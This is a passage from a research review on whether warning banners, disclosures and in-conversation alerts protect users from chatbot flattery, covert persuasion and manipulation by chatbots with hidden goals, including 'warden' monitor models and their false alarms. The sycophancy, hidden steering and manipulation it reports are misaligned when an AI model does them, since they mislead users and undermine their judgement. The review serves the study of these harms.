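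The shorter warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08, so the contrast between perception and judgement is less sharp than it first looks. The two warnings had almost identical estimated effects on feeling in the right. If the four groups were about equal in size, combining the two warned groups would give an effect of roughly −0.09 on that measure, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.01, and an effect of only about 0.03 on willingness to repair.

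Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so it can't show what share of the flattery's influence a banner removed. Cheng's live chats allow a rough guess, because they used the same questions and a similar chatbot. The intervals in that study imply standard deviations of about 1.6 points for feeling in the right and 1.9 for willingness to repair. Approval instead of disapproval therefore shifted the two by about 0.63 and 0.26 standard deviations. Measured against those shifts, the shorter warning removed:

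- about 13 per cent of the effect on feeling in the right, and at most 30 per cent;
- about 23 per cent of the effect on willingness to repair, and at most 66 per cent.

If half of the gap in Cheng's study came from the disapproving chatbot, all of these shares would double. The banner may have done nothing, but the data don't rule out a reduction of a quarter, which is about how much a notice of political bias reduced the effect of ChatGPT's corrections. A better experiment would give some people a flattering chatbot and others a neutral one, and show the banner to only some people in each group.

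### Flattery that goes unnoticed

People often fail to notice flattery aimed at them. Bo, Deng and colleagues (2025) had people solve problems with the help of chatbots, one of which validated their misconceptions, and 71 per cent of participants noticed no sycophantic traits. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called a chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had merely echoed them.

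A compliment can also feel earned. When a chatbot calls someone's argument insightful, she can easily explain the praise by assuming the argument is good. She might find that harder to believe if she had first watched the same chatbot praise everyone else.

Chatbot flattery affects political opinions as well as quarrels. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) as evidence that warning labels do not reduce the overconfidence these chatbots produce in political discussions.

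McGuire designed inoculation to protect people's beliefs by refuting objections to them. Inoculating people against flattery would instead mean showing them why the arguments *for* their view might be weak, which they have much less reason to welcome. An inoculation could refute some typical flattering replies in advance, for example by pointing out that "you did what was right for you" is true of nearly every selfish act, but this would also challenge the user's own excuse.

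### Influence without trust

If people accept flattery because they trust the chatbot, lowering that trust should weaken the flattery's influence. One of Cheng's experiments with imagined disputes came close to testing this. All 801 participants read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. People who thought it came from an AI gave it 1.09 points less moral trust and rated its quality 0.64 points lower. But the effect of flattery on participants' judgement of who was right, and on their willingness to repair the relationship, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

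In the same experiment, however, flattery had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective. Each step up in perceived objectivity added 0.72 points to flattery's effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right. A warning that makes a chatbot seem less objective should therefore help at least a little.

The banners hardly changed how objective the chatbot seemed, though, so they should have weakened the flattery's effect very little. If a "step" is one standard deviation, a fall of 0.11 in perceived objectivity should weaken the effect by 0.11 × 0.72 = 0.08 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated a reduction of 0.08 standard deviations, but their study was too small to detect either amount reliably. Perhaps the banners failed because they were too mild.

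However, the 0.72 may overstate how much perceived objectivity matters. Cheng and colleagues did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, and some people may have called a reply objective because they already agreed with it.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood. Neither of their banners warning about flattery significantly lowered people's ratings of how understood, validated, accepted and cared for the chatbot had made them feel. This makes sense, because a chatbot that accurately repeats someone's reasons has shown that it followed them, whatever its motives. They also cite a marketing study by Chan and Sengupta (2010) for the finding that flattery continues to influence people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere.

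Nobody has shown that a warning works better when it also reduces the feeling of being understood, so this explanation remains untested. Some people want that feeling and know where it comes from. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions among ChatGPT users, found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. If they read a banner about the chatbot's tendency to agree, they would not regard that tendency as a fault.

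Warnings can also change behaviour without changing perceptions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways of protecting people from a manipulative chatbot in an experiment with about 150 participants. A just-in-time alert made people less likely to comply, but they did not report being more aware of manipulation. Asking people what they think of a chatbot is therefore a poor way to find out whether a warning works, because it can overstate or understate the warning's effect.

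### Agreement gives people nothing to resist

In the older experiments, warnings worked best when a message attacked a view that mattered to people, who then prepared to defend it. A flattering chatbot supports the user's view, so preparing to defend that view gives no protection. People tend to think of reasons why they were right when they feel under suspicion, and a user who responds to the banner this way ends up agreeing with the chatbot.

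Suppose the woman who is retraining had promised to look after her sister's children on Saturday, but cancelled by text that morning to study for an entrance test. Her sister had to miss a shift and is no longer speaking to her. The woman describes this to a chatbot beneath a banner warning about flattery. The chatbot replies that the test was important, that she was exhausted, and that protecting her study time was a reasonable choice.

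A user reads the warning banner and asks herself whether she is wrong this time. She remembers that the test was important and that she was exhausted, as the chatbot said, so its reply seems fair. The chatbot didn't mention her sister's lost pay, and the banner gives her no reason to think of it.

She can accept the warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" and still think she is right this time, because it only describes what the chatbot might do. Ibrahim and colleagues think general warnings may fail because people don't see them as personally relevant, especially since people tend to believe others are more easily influenced than they are. They add that a label might even backfire by making users feel they understand how the system works, which other research has linked to greater reliance on AI advice.

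Even if she dismissed the chatbot's verdict completely, she would still remember its arguments. Before the conversation, she may have felt guilty about cancelling so late. Now she also has a well-phrased explanation of why she had to. The banner gives her reason to distrust the chatbot's opinion of her, but the explanation consists of facts about her own week. She would have to think about her sister's week to see what it leaves out.

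A more useful notice might point out the omission instead of the flattery: "This chatbot has heard only your side. What would the other person say happened?" Unlike the banners in the experiment, it would tell her what to think about. Nobody seems to have tested such a notice. Ibrahim and colleagues would rather change the chatbot, for example by having it offer several perspectives or ask questions before it expresses any approval.

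### People who already discount flattery

Another possibility is that warnings add little because many users already allow for flattery. The best evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or what to forecast for the stock market. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

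The ordinary chatbot flattered people, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up making choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the opposite. If people had taken the chatbot's arguments at face value, their choices should have moved further apart.

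Conlon and Schwardmann think people extract the information from the advice and adjust for its slant. For example, suppose someone thinks her plan has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and the chatbot approves of it.

| How often the chatbot approves of good plans | How often it approves of bad plans | What its approval should lead her to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% chance that the plan is good |
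| 95% | 51% | 65% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last column is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two, because she began by thinking both possibilities equally likely. A user who knows how often the chatbot approves of bad plans can interpret its approval correctly, however much it flatters. Flattery misleads her only when there is more of it than she expects. This would explain why people's choices converged less with the extra-sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one, though even the extra-sycophantic one did not make them diverge significantly more than having no chatbot. Choices also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users, which would make sense if regular users had learned how much to discount a chatbot's approval.

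If a user already knows that a chatbot sometimes approves of bad plans, a banner that repeats this without including how often it happens gives her no reason to change her conclusion. It may still lower her opinion of the chatbot when a researcher asks, because it has just reminded her of the chatbot's faults.

However, Conlon and Schwardmann infer from the pattern of choices that people discounted the chatbot's advice; the experiment did not observe this. People may instead have learned something from the chatbot without making any allowance for its flattery, a simpler explanation that covers much of the same evidence. Slanted advice still contained some opposing arguments and useful facts, and people's choices moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard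 deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann's result does not contradict Cheng's, because the two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. Investing also differs from a quarrel because a chatbot has information about investing that the user lacks, so she can learn something even from a flattering one. Its only information about the quarrel is what she has told it, so if she leaves out her sister's missed shift, discounting the chatbot's answer will not correct for the omission.

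Some users get around this by testing the chatbot. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who submitted deliberately weak ideas to see whether ChatGPT would praise them, or who posed as someone else. The woman could describe the cancelled Saturday as if she were her sister. If the chatbot sided with the sister as warmly as it had sided with her, she would know that its approval was not evidence of who was right. Writing the account would also have made her state what her sister had lost that day.

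## What must a user be able to do for a warning to work?

Warnings seem to work when users can notice the influence, want to resist it and are able to. People who debated a chatbot after reading its instructions could do all this more easily than people who wrote with a biased tool or told a flattering chatbot about a quarrel. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the results. But no experiment has compared the three situations directly, and some studies could easily have missed a modest benefit.

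### Correcting a judgement

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed research on "mental contamination", their term for unwanted influences that people can't observe or control. The evidence on warnings already conflicted. In a passage that Econlib (2010) quotes, they report that awareness of an influence sometimes removed it, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes made no difference.

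Wilson and Brekke argued that to avoid such an influence, a person must be aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her response to adjust it. A warning can easily make her aware of the influence and sometimes of its direction, but rarely of its size, because nobody knows how far a message will move a particular person.

*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) tested warnings against anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. In the study, 408 students guessed how many doctors the local phone book listed. Most of them first received an unrelated "ID number" and judged whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors. Students who received no number guessed 219 on average. The researchers warned seven groups about anchoring in different ways and at different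 moments, and all seven still guessed significantly more than 219.

Judging by the group averages, some of the warnings seem to have helped, although Wilson and colleagues called them unsuccessful. One group made a first guess before reading any warning and averaged 745. Before comparing the numbers, three groups learned that large numbers push guesses up, and they averaged between 487 and 539. Measured against the 745, those warnings removed 40 to 50 per cent of the anchor's effect. This estimate is rough because each group had only about 45 people and a few very high guesses can distort an average.

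Another group of students read a false warning that large numbers push guesses down. Their guesses averaged 641, significantly higher than the average for the three correctly warned groups combined. People apparently adjusted their guesses in whichever direction the researchers had suggested.

Wanting to be accurate was not enough. In a separate experiment with 58 students, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to whoever came closest to the right answer, but the prize did not reduce anchoring.

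### Too little or too much

Duane Wegener and Richard Petty built a general model on this idea in the 1990s. In their flexible correction model, people adjust for the bias they believe they have, which may differ from the bias they actually have.

Suppose the woman whose assistant praised basic income would otherwise have rated her support for it at 50 out of 100, but the praise raised her rating to 60. She then learns that the assistant favours the policy, and lowers her rating by however much she thinks the praise raised it.

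| Her estimate of the influence | Her corrected answer | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | +10 |
| 4 points | 56 | +6 (undercorrection) |
| 10 points | 50 | 0 |
| 18 points | 42 | −8 (overcorrection) |

If the remark had not moved her at all, subtracting 10 points would create an error where there had been none.

Averages can hide such mistakes. If one user stays at 60 and another subtracts 20 points to reach 40, their average of 50 is right, but each is off by 10. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared group averages, so although their disclosure halved the average shift, it may not have halved each person's error.

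In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) produced an overcorrection in the laboratory. Students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of final-year exams. The speaker had either praised them or called them less mature than students at the rival University of Michigan. Just before giving their opinions of the exams, half read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

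| Speaker | Support for the exams, no instruction | Support, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 10.57 | 9.29 |
| Dislikeable | 7.21 | 11.64 |

With the instruction, the insulting speaker became the more persuasive one. Some of these students had good reason to read the speech closely, because they believed the exams would start the following year. Without the instruction, the speaker's manner had made almost no difference in this group (9.00 against 8.43 on a scale from −16 to 16), so those who corrected for it were removing a bias they didn't have. The experiment had only 56 students in eight groups, but an earlier one with 120 also showed a slight reversal. *Overcorrection* describes a similar effect in hiring, where people rated a job candidate more highly when a negative reference turned out to be irrelevant than when there had never been one.

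The second experiment also shows that an instruction to correct can fail when people don't want to follow it. Midway through the experiment, Michigan's football team beat an undefeated Ohio State. Students who took part after the game said they had made less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction had no effect on them. Petty and colleagues, who analysed these students separately, suspect that people may not correct for a strong feeling if they think it is justified. Someone who believes she has earned a chatbot's approval may likewise see no reason to correct for how it makes her feel.

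Correcting an opinion is different from examining a message. In the first experiment, good arguments persuaded students more than bad ones, and the instruction to correct did not change that difference. It was unlikely to, because students received it after reading the speech. A warning before a debate can prompt people both to examine the arguments and to correct their opinions. Someone who objects to each argument as it comes up has less to correct for afterwards and doesn't need to estimate how much they were influenced.

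### Warnings that leave the noticing to the user

Many warnings are conditional, like the banner telling users that a chatbot "may" agree with them when they are wrong. *The smell of bias* reports three studies, with 333 students, that compared conditional and unconditional warnings. Students told that something was biasing their judgement, and that they should correct for it, did so in every condition. Those told to correct only if they felt there might be a bias corrected when its source was obvious but not when it was subtle. One of the researchers, Diederik Stapel, later admitted to inventing data in other studies, so this result needs independent support.

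If it holds, a conditional warning fails where users need it most, as with a writing tool whose bias most of them don't notice.

### Why people exempt themselves

People can also accept a warning but assume it applies to someone else. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this tendency the third-person effect in 1983, after noticing that people expect the media to influence others more than themselves.

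Wilson and colleagues found that students guessing the number of doctors thought an ID number they had seen affected other people slightly more than themselves. On a scale where 5 meant no effect, they rated its effect on themselves at 5.23 and on other people at 5.53. The average rating for other people ranged from 4.92 to 6.06 depending on the warning, but students' ratings of themselves did not differ significantly across warnings. Students who said the number had not affected them still guessed 365 on average, compared with 219 among students who had seen no number.

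Trying harder may even strengthen the illusion. In the experiment with the prize, students competing for it on the doctors question thought the number had influenced them less than other people, while students whose prize depended on a different question thought it had influenced them more. The number actually affected both groups about equally, though only 22 students gave these ratings.

In experiments published in 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues taught students to distinguish advertisements that used a real authority from those that used a fake one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. After the training, students found the fake authorities less persuasive and the real ones more so, which means they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. In a second experiment, the training carried over to advertisements they hadn't seen before, and its effect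 persisted after a delay and outside the laboratory.

In the third experiment, the students first rated a deceptive advertisement. The researchers told one group that people are vulnerable to such advertisements. They asked another group to look back at their own ratings, and pointed out that anyone who had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing had been fooled. This second group resisted deceptive advertisements most, apparently because its members had been shown their own mistake rather than just told that people are vulnerable.

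This would be harder to do for an opinion than for a fake stockbroker, because no single fact proves that the woman's new view of basic income is mistaken. The maker of a writing tool could instead show her two letters that open with her own words, one completed by a tool that favoured basic income and the other by a tool that opposed it. She would see how easily her opening could have led to a different letter, though she might still conclude that her own letter was right.

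### The three situations compared

The table applies Wilson and Brekke's conditions to three experiments with warnings. "Measured" means researchers collected data on the point, and "inferred" means the entry is a judgement based on the experiment's design or on other findings.

| The user… | Chatbot debate, with intent disclosure | Biased writing tool, with warning | Flattering adviser, with banner |
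|---|---|---|---|
| notices the influence | Yes: persuasion knowledge rose by 0.71 on a 7-point scale (measured) | Mostly not: about three quarters of the tool's users called it reasonable and balanced (measured) | Partly: perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations (measured) |
| wants to correct it | Probably: the campaign's methods seemed less acceptable (inferred) | Unclear: writers regarded the essay as their own (inferred) | Doubtful: the chatbot is on their side (inferred) |
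| knows its direction | Yes: the card named it, and 79% recalled the disclosure (measured) | Probably not: the warning doesn't seem to have named a side (inferred) | Yes, if they think the banner applies to them (inferred) |
| knows its size | No (inferred) | No: most denied any influence (measured) | No (inferred) |
| can adjust | Yes: open disagreement in 15.5% of chats, against 7.1% without a notice (measured) | Hardly: they don't know what they would have written alone (inferred) | Hardly: they have only their own account of the quarrel (inferred) |

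Nobody in these experiments knew the size of the influence, but the disclosure still halved it in the debate. So people need to know the size of an influence to correct for it exactly, but they can partly correct for it without knowing, at least when they can reject arguments one at a time.

The evidence is mixed on whether a warning works better when it names the direction of the AI's influence. Naming the direction seemed to matter in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment but added little in Orchinik and Rand's, where the chatbot argued openly for one side. It may help mainly when the influence is hidden.

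Wanting to defend an existing opinion seems to matter less than the older experiments suggest. People who began with less support for a policy argued more with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the disclosure's effect depended on initial support. The researchers might have missed a moderate difference.

The ability to adjust most plausibly explains the contrast, because a debate gives people separate claims to reject and time to reject them. But the table can't show which condition mattered most, because the debaters were better off on almost every row and most entries for the other two situations are inferences.

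### Simpler explanations

The results might also conflict because researchers measured different things. In *Sensed but Not Told*, people rated a chatbot as less persuasive after learning that it had been adapting to signals from their bodies, but their attitudes changed no differently than before. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so fatigue or familiarity could have lowered the ratings. The difference in measures helps explain why a warning about flattery can lower trust more clearly than it changes judgement. It doesn't explain why a warning worked in the chatbot debate but not with the writing tool, since both experiments measured opinions on public issues.

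Some influences may also be too small for a study to detect their reduction. If a warning halves an influence of *d* = 0.2, the warned and unwarned groups differ by only 0.1 standard deviations. A study needs about 1,570 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With 500 per group, roughly what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had, it would miss the difference about two times in three. Halving an influence of 0.5 produces a difference of 0.25, which a study can detect with the same probability using about 250 people per group. A warning that halves the influence each time could therefore appear to work against a strong persuader but not against a weak one.

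This explanation fits some of the failures. The writing tools in the 2023 experiment shifted opinions by about 0.2, and testing a warning against an effect that small would take thousands of people. Approval from a chatbot, compared with disapproval, changed people's willingness to repair a quarrel by only about 0.26. But the writing tool in the 2026 experiments moved people about as far as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot did, so a warning had about as much influence to remove in both cases.

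The writing experiment may have missed a real effect by chance, since it had roughly a one-in-four chance of missing a warning that halved the shift. But the debriefing had no significant effect either. If the warning and the debriefing had each halved the shift, both results would have been non-significant only about one time in eight. So it is unlikely that both worked as well as the chatbot disclosure.

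The intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by 0.25 standard deviations, and the shorter flattery banner reduced people's feeling of being in the right by 0.08. The difference of 0.17 (95 per cent interval about 0.03 to 0.31) is probably not due to chance alone. However, the two figures measure different outcomes, and comparing them can't show whether the warnings removed different shares of the influence.

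The last rival explanation is that warned participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Wilson and colleagues considered whether their students had raised or lowered their guesses simply to go along with the warning. They thought this unlikely because the answers were anonymous, but people can want to be good participants even when nobody knows who they are.

A wish to please could make the warning in the chatbot debate look more protective than it was, but it doesn't easily explain why the other warnings failed. If people were only trying to please, the flattery banners should have worked better, because they made it fairly clear that a sensible person would feel less in the right. People did lower their ratings of the chatbot, but they hardly changed their ratings of themselves.

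### An experiment that could decide

A researcher could tell these explanations apart by giving the same warning against different kinds of influence while keeping the topic and questions the same. She would recruit people who lean slightly towards a basic income and ask for their opinions some weeks beforehand. Each person would then debate the policy with a chatbot that argued for it, write about it with a tool that favoured it, or explain their view to a chatbot that praised it. All three would push people towards supporting a basic income, and she could use a pilot study to adjust them until they moved unwarned people by about the same amount.

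Half of the participants would read a notice that suited all three situations equally well: "This AI has instructions to make you more favourable to a universal basic income." The researcher would also need a neutral version of each AI, with and without the notice. These would show how far opinions drift without persuasion, and whether the notice makes people correct for persuasion that didn't happen. The notice would be false for people with a neutral AI, so she would have to tell them afterwards.

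Everyone would answer the same questions straight after the task, and again the next day in a survey that seemed to come from someone else.

| If the conflict comes from… | the experiment should find that… |
|---|---|
| what users are able to do | the notice protects people much better in the debate than with the other two AIs |
| different outcomes | the notice protects people about equally, now that the questions are the same |
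| small influences | the notice removes a similar share everywhere, now that the influences are equally strong |
| a wish to please | the protection largely disappears in the second survey |

The second and third rows predict almost the same result. To tell them apart, the researcher could add a weaker version of the debating chatbot. If small influences are the problem, the notice should remove the same percentage of the weaker chatbot's effect as of the original's, but fewer points.

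Such a study would have to be large because it compares two reductions in influence. Suppose each AI shifted unwarned people's opinions by 0.5 standard deviations, and the notice halved this shift in the debate but did not reduce it with the writing tool. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent probability would take about 500 people in each of the twelve main groups, or 6,000 in all. If the notice reduced the shift by half in the debate and by a quarter with the writing tool, the study would need about 24,000 people. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would lower both numbers.

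## How well would warnings protect people in everyday use?

A notice would probably protect people less in everyday use than in an experiment, because they might see it dozens of times before the one conversation where it matters. The danger also looks smaller in everyday use, at least from chatbots that try to persuade people with passing remarks. Alerts during a manipulative conversation have worked better than most advance notices, but they require a way to recognise manipulation, and they put some people off good advice.

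### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues gives the best estimate so far of what an assistant like the woman's can achieve. For eight weeks, 1,422 of the 3,160 participants, all registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, used an assistant that secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income. When a conversation touched on jobs, money or taxes, it was instructed to add one or two sentences about the policy, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". The other 1,738 used an ordinary version. At the end, 632 of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

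| | Eight weeks of passing remarks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The passing remarks shifted attitudes about a tenth as much as the overt conversation. Averaged over all users, that is the same as if one in ten had held the overt conversation and the rest had held none.

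One reason is that the remarks were rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never encountered a mention. After five weeks only a third had encountered one, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching the final 60 per cent would have taken another 11 weeks without those changes.

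The rarity of the remarks doesn't fully explain their small effect, though. Assigning people to the slanted assistant raised the share who heard it argue its side by 51 percentage points. If the remarks affected only the people who heard them, the effect on those people was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07, still far below 0.36. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, but changed their minds no more. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in conversations that mentioned it, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

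Part of the gap comes from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the overt conversation immediately, but some people had heard the slanted assistant's last remark weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening for a remark in the previous 24 hours, its effect was 0.10. That figure is only a rough guide, because whether people were in this group depended on how they used the chatbot.

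A hidden slant can shift attitudes more when people discuss the subject at length. In a pilot on the same platform, the researchers gave participants an incentive to talk about social media with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed either to stress the benefits for mental health or to cover both sides. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The difference was still 0.10 three weeks later but had almost disappeared after nine weeks.

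People trusted the assistant that argued about basic income no less than the control group trusted theirs, but they found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that made its assistant argue more often or more forcefully would risk losing more users.

### What a small effect implies for warnings

Velez and colleagues did not test any warnings, but the effect they measured was so small that a warning could prevent little persuasion in this situation. A warning that halved the effect of the passing remarks would reduce the shift in people's opinions by 0.017 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 54,000 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reduction, or about 11,000 if it adjusted for earlier opinions as successfully as theirs did. Even a small loss of trust in the assistant's good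 advice could harm users more than the warning helped them. The balance of benefit and harm is different for a society, because one company can reach millions of voters, and Velez and colleagues point out that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

Other kinds of hidden influence may reach people far more often. People using a writing tool bring up the subject themselves and then see repeated suggestions about it. Nobody has measured how often people write about disputed questions with such a tool, so its effect outside the laboratory could be large or small. A chatbot can flatter people whenever they describe a plan or a quarrel, so flattery is unlikely to be limited by a lack of opportunities, as the remarks about basic income were.

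The choice of topic probably made persuasion easier. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and 72 per cent of participants never used the more capable of the two models, both of which made persuasion harder. A company could also train a model to be persuasive, or have it draw on biased sources, instead of only adding a paragraph to its instructions.

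Everyone in the experiment also knew they were in a study, and the researchers had told them at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. This was, in effect, a very general forewarning. The comparison groups received it too, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Without any such warning, people's views might have changed more.

### Why one notice may not last

In the field experiment, people with the slanted assistant averaged about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, and it mentioned basic income in about two of them. If a banner had warned them in every conversation that the AI might try to influence their opinions, they would have seen it about 63 times when the assistant wasn't trying to change their mind about basic income.

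Browsers warn people about malware, and email programs warn them about phishing, in which a message poses as a bank or employer to steal a password. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that most quantitative studies found users dismiss security and privacy notifications more often than researchers would like. Some of these researchers blame habituation, meaning that people respond less to a notice the more often they see it. Others found that people misunderstood the warnings.

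The review in *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that varying a warning's design slows habituation, but also that better design doesn't prevent every unsafe action. Browser warnings also have an advantage over AI banners because they usually appear when software has detected a problem with a particular page. A banner that appears in every conversation doesn't show which ones deserve attention.

Familiar disclaimers might also reassure people. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may take a line such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more because of it. For now, this is a hypothesis about AI disclaimers.

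A person who remembers the notice must still connect it with what she is reading, perhaps weeks later and in a conversation about nursing courses rather than politics. A reminder during that conversation would help her more than a better notice weeks before, but only if something could detect that she needed it. Delay also weakens technique training, whose effects tend to fade within weeks unless people repeat it.

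### Help during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing people towards risky financial decisions, and used tactics like flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

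After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the interface. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might influence them and what hidden goal it might serve.

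People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3. This 78 per cent reduction (interval roughly 59 to 98) is larger than the reduction from the intent disclosure in the political debates. The comparison is loose because this chatbot gave harmful advice and used recognisable tactics, so people had more to object to.

Users could benefit without confronting the chatbot. They carried on the conversation without resisting in 40.5 per cent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. Far more often than that, they disputed what it had said or asked for something more specific. People who more often carried on without resisting also moved further towards the chatbot's position. But those who were harder to persuade may have argued more, so this doesn't show that arguing protected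 anyone.

The interface lowered people's opinion of the chatbot on every measure, including its ethics, reliability and competence. That was reasonable here, because the chatbot was manipulating them. Smith and colleagues did not test the interface with an honest chatbot, so they could not measure how much good advice it would lead people to reject. They also tested it for only one session, and with repeated use its tags might become as easy to ignore as any other warning.

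A bigger obstacle is that the interface relied on a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, stating the tactic and hidden goal it was about to use. A company that is secretly manipulating its users won't provide such a plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other on 100 replies. A language model's agreement with them was close to chance (between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

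### The price of false alarms

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads only the user's conversation with a chatbot as it unfolds and sends the user a private note when it suspects manipulation. It can't block or change what the chatbot writes. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with a chatbot's help: whom to hire, which of their files a coding assistant could open, which fund to invest in, and which business strategy to present to a board. In two of the four, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee.

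People made the decision that the manipulative chatbot was promoting 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one, although the warden was a weaker model than the chatbot it was monitoring. The reduction was largest for investments (45 percentage points) and smallest for hiring (19 percentage points, not statistically significant).

The warden also raised false alarms. When the chatbot was honest, the share of people who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden than without. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In one investment conversation, it warned that an honest chatbot was "consistently emphasizing" a particular fund.

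Half of all conversations in the experiment were manipulative, so a benefit of 35 points far outweighed a loss of 8.6. The table applies the same two figures to 1,000 decisions when manipulation is rarer.

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 175 | 43 |
| 20% | 70 | 69 |
| 3.4% (how often the slanted assistant mentioned basic income) | 12 | 83 |

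The losses outnumber the gains unless at least about one conversation in five is manipulative. A warden could still be worth having, because one kind of mistake can do more harm than the other. Someone who gives a stranger's program access to all her files may lose much more than someone who turns down a reasonable request. In the file task, many people who heeded a false alarm offered narrower access instead of refusing, so they lost little. The 8.6-point loss is also uncertain because each group had only roughly 120 honest conversations, and the true figure could be close to zero or about twice as high. Even so, a warden for everyday use would need a much lower rate of false alarms than this one.

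Better models and better instructions might achieve that. In simulations with language models as the users, wardens differed widely in how they balanced catching manipulation against disturbing honest conversations. Wardens whose warnings included reasons also protected the simulated users better, by 23 points, than wardens that could only announce a risk. These results are mainly useful for comparing designs, because Wachowiak and colleagues found that the simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did.

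Another option is to help users check an answer instead of telling them to distrust it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried a health assistant that gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Nearly half did so when checking was optional, though they may have been more sceptical to begin with. Checking also works better against false claims than one-sided ones. If the woman had checked the claim that a regular payment would help with her rent, she would have found that it was true.

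### Knowing about a method without seeing it at work

Some disclosures tell users what a system can do but not what it is doing at a given moment. *Sensed but Not Told*, a study from November 2026, shows that users can do little with such disclosures. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the participant's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned of this only after the second conversation.

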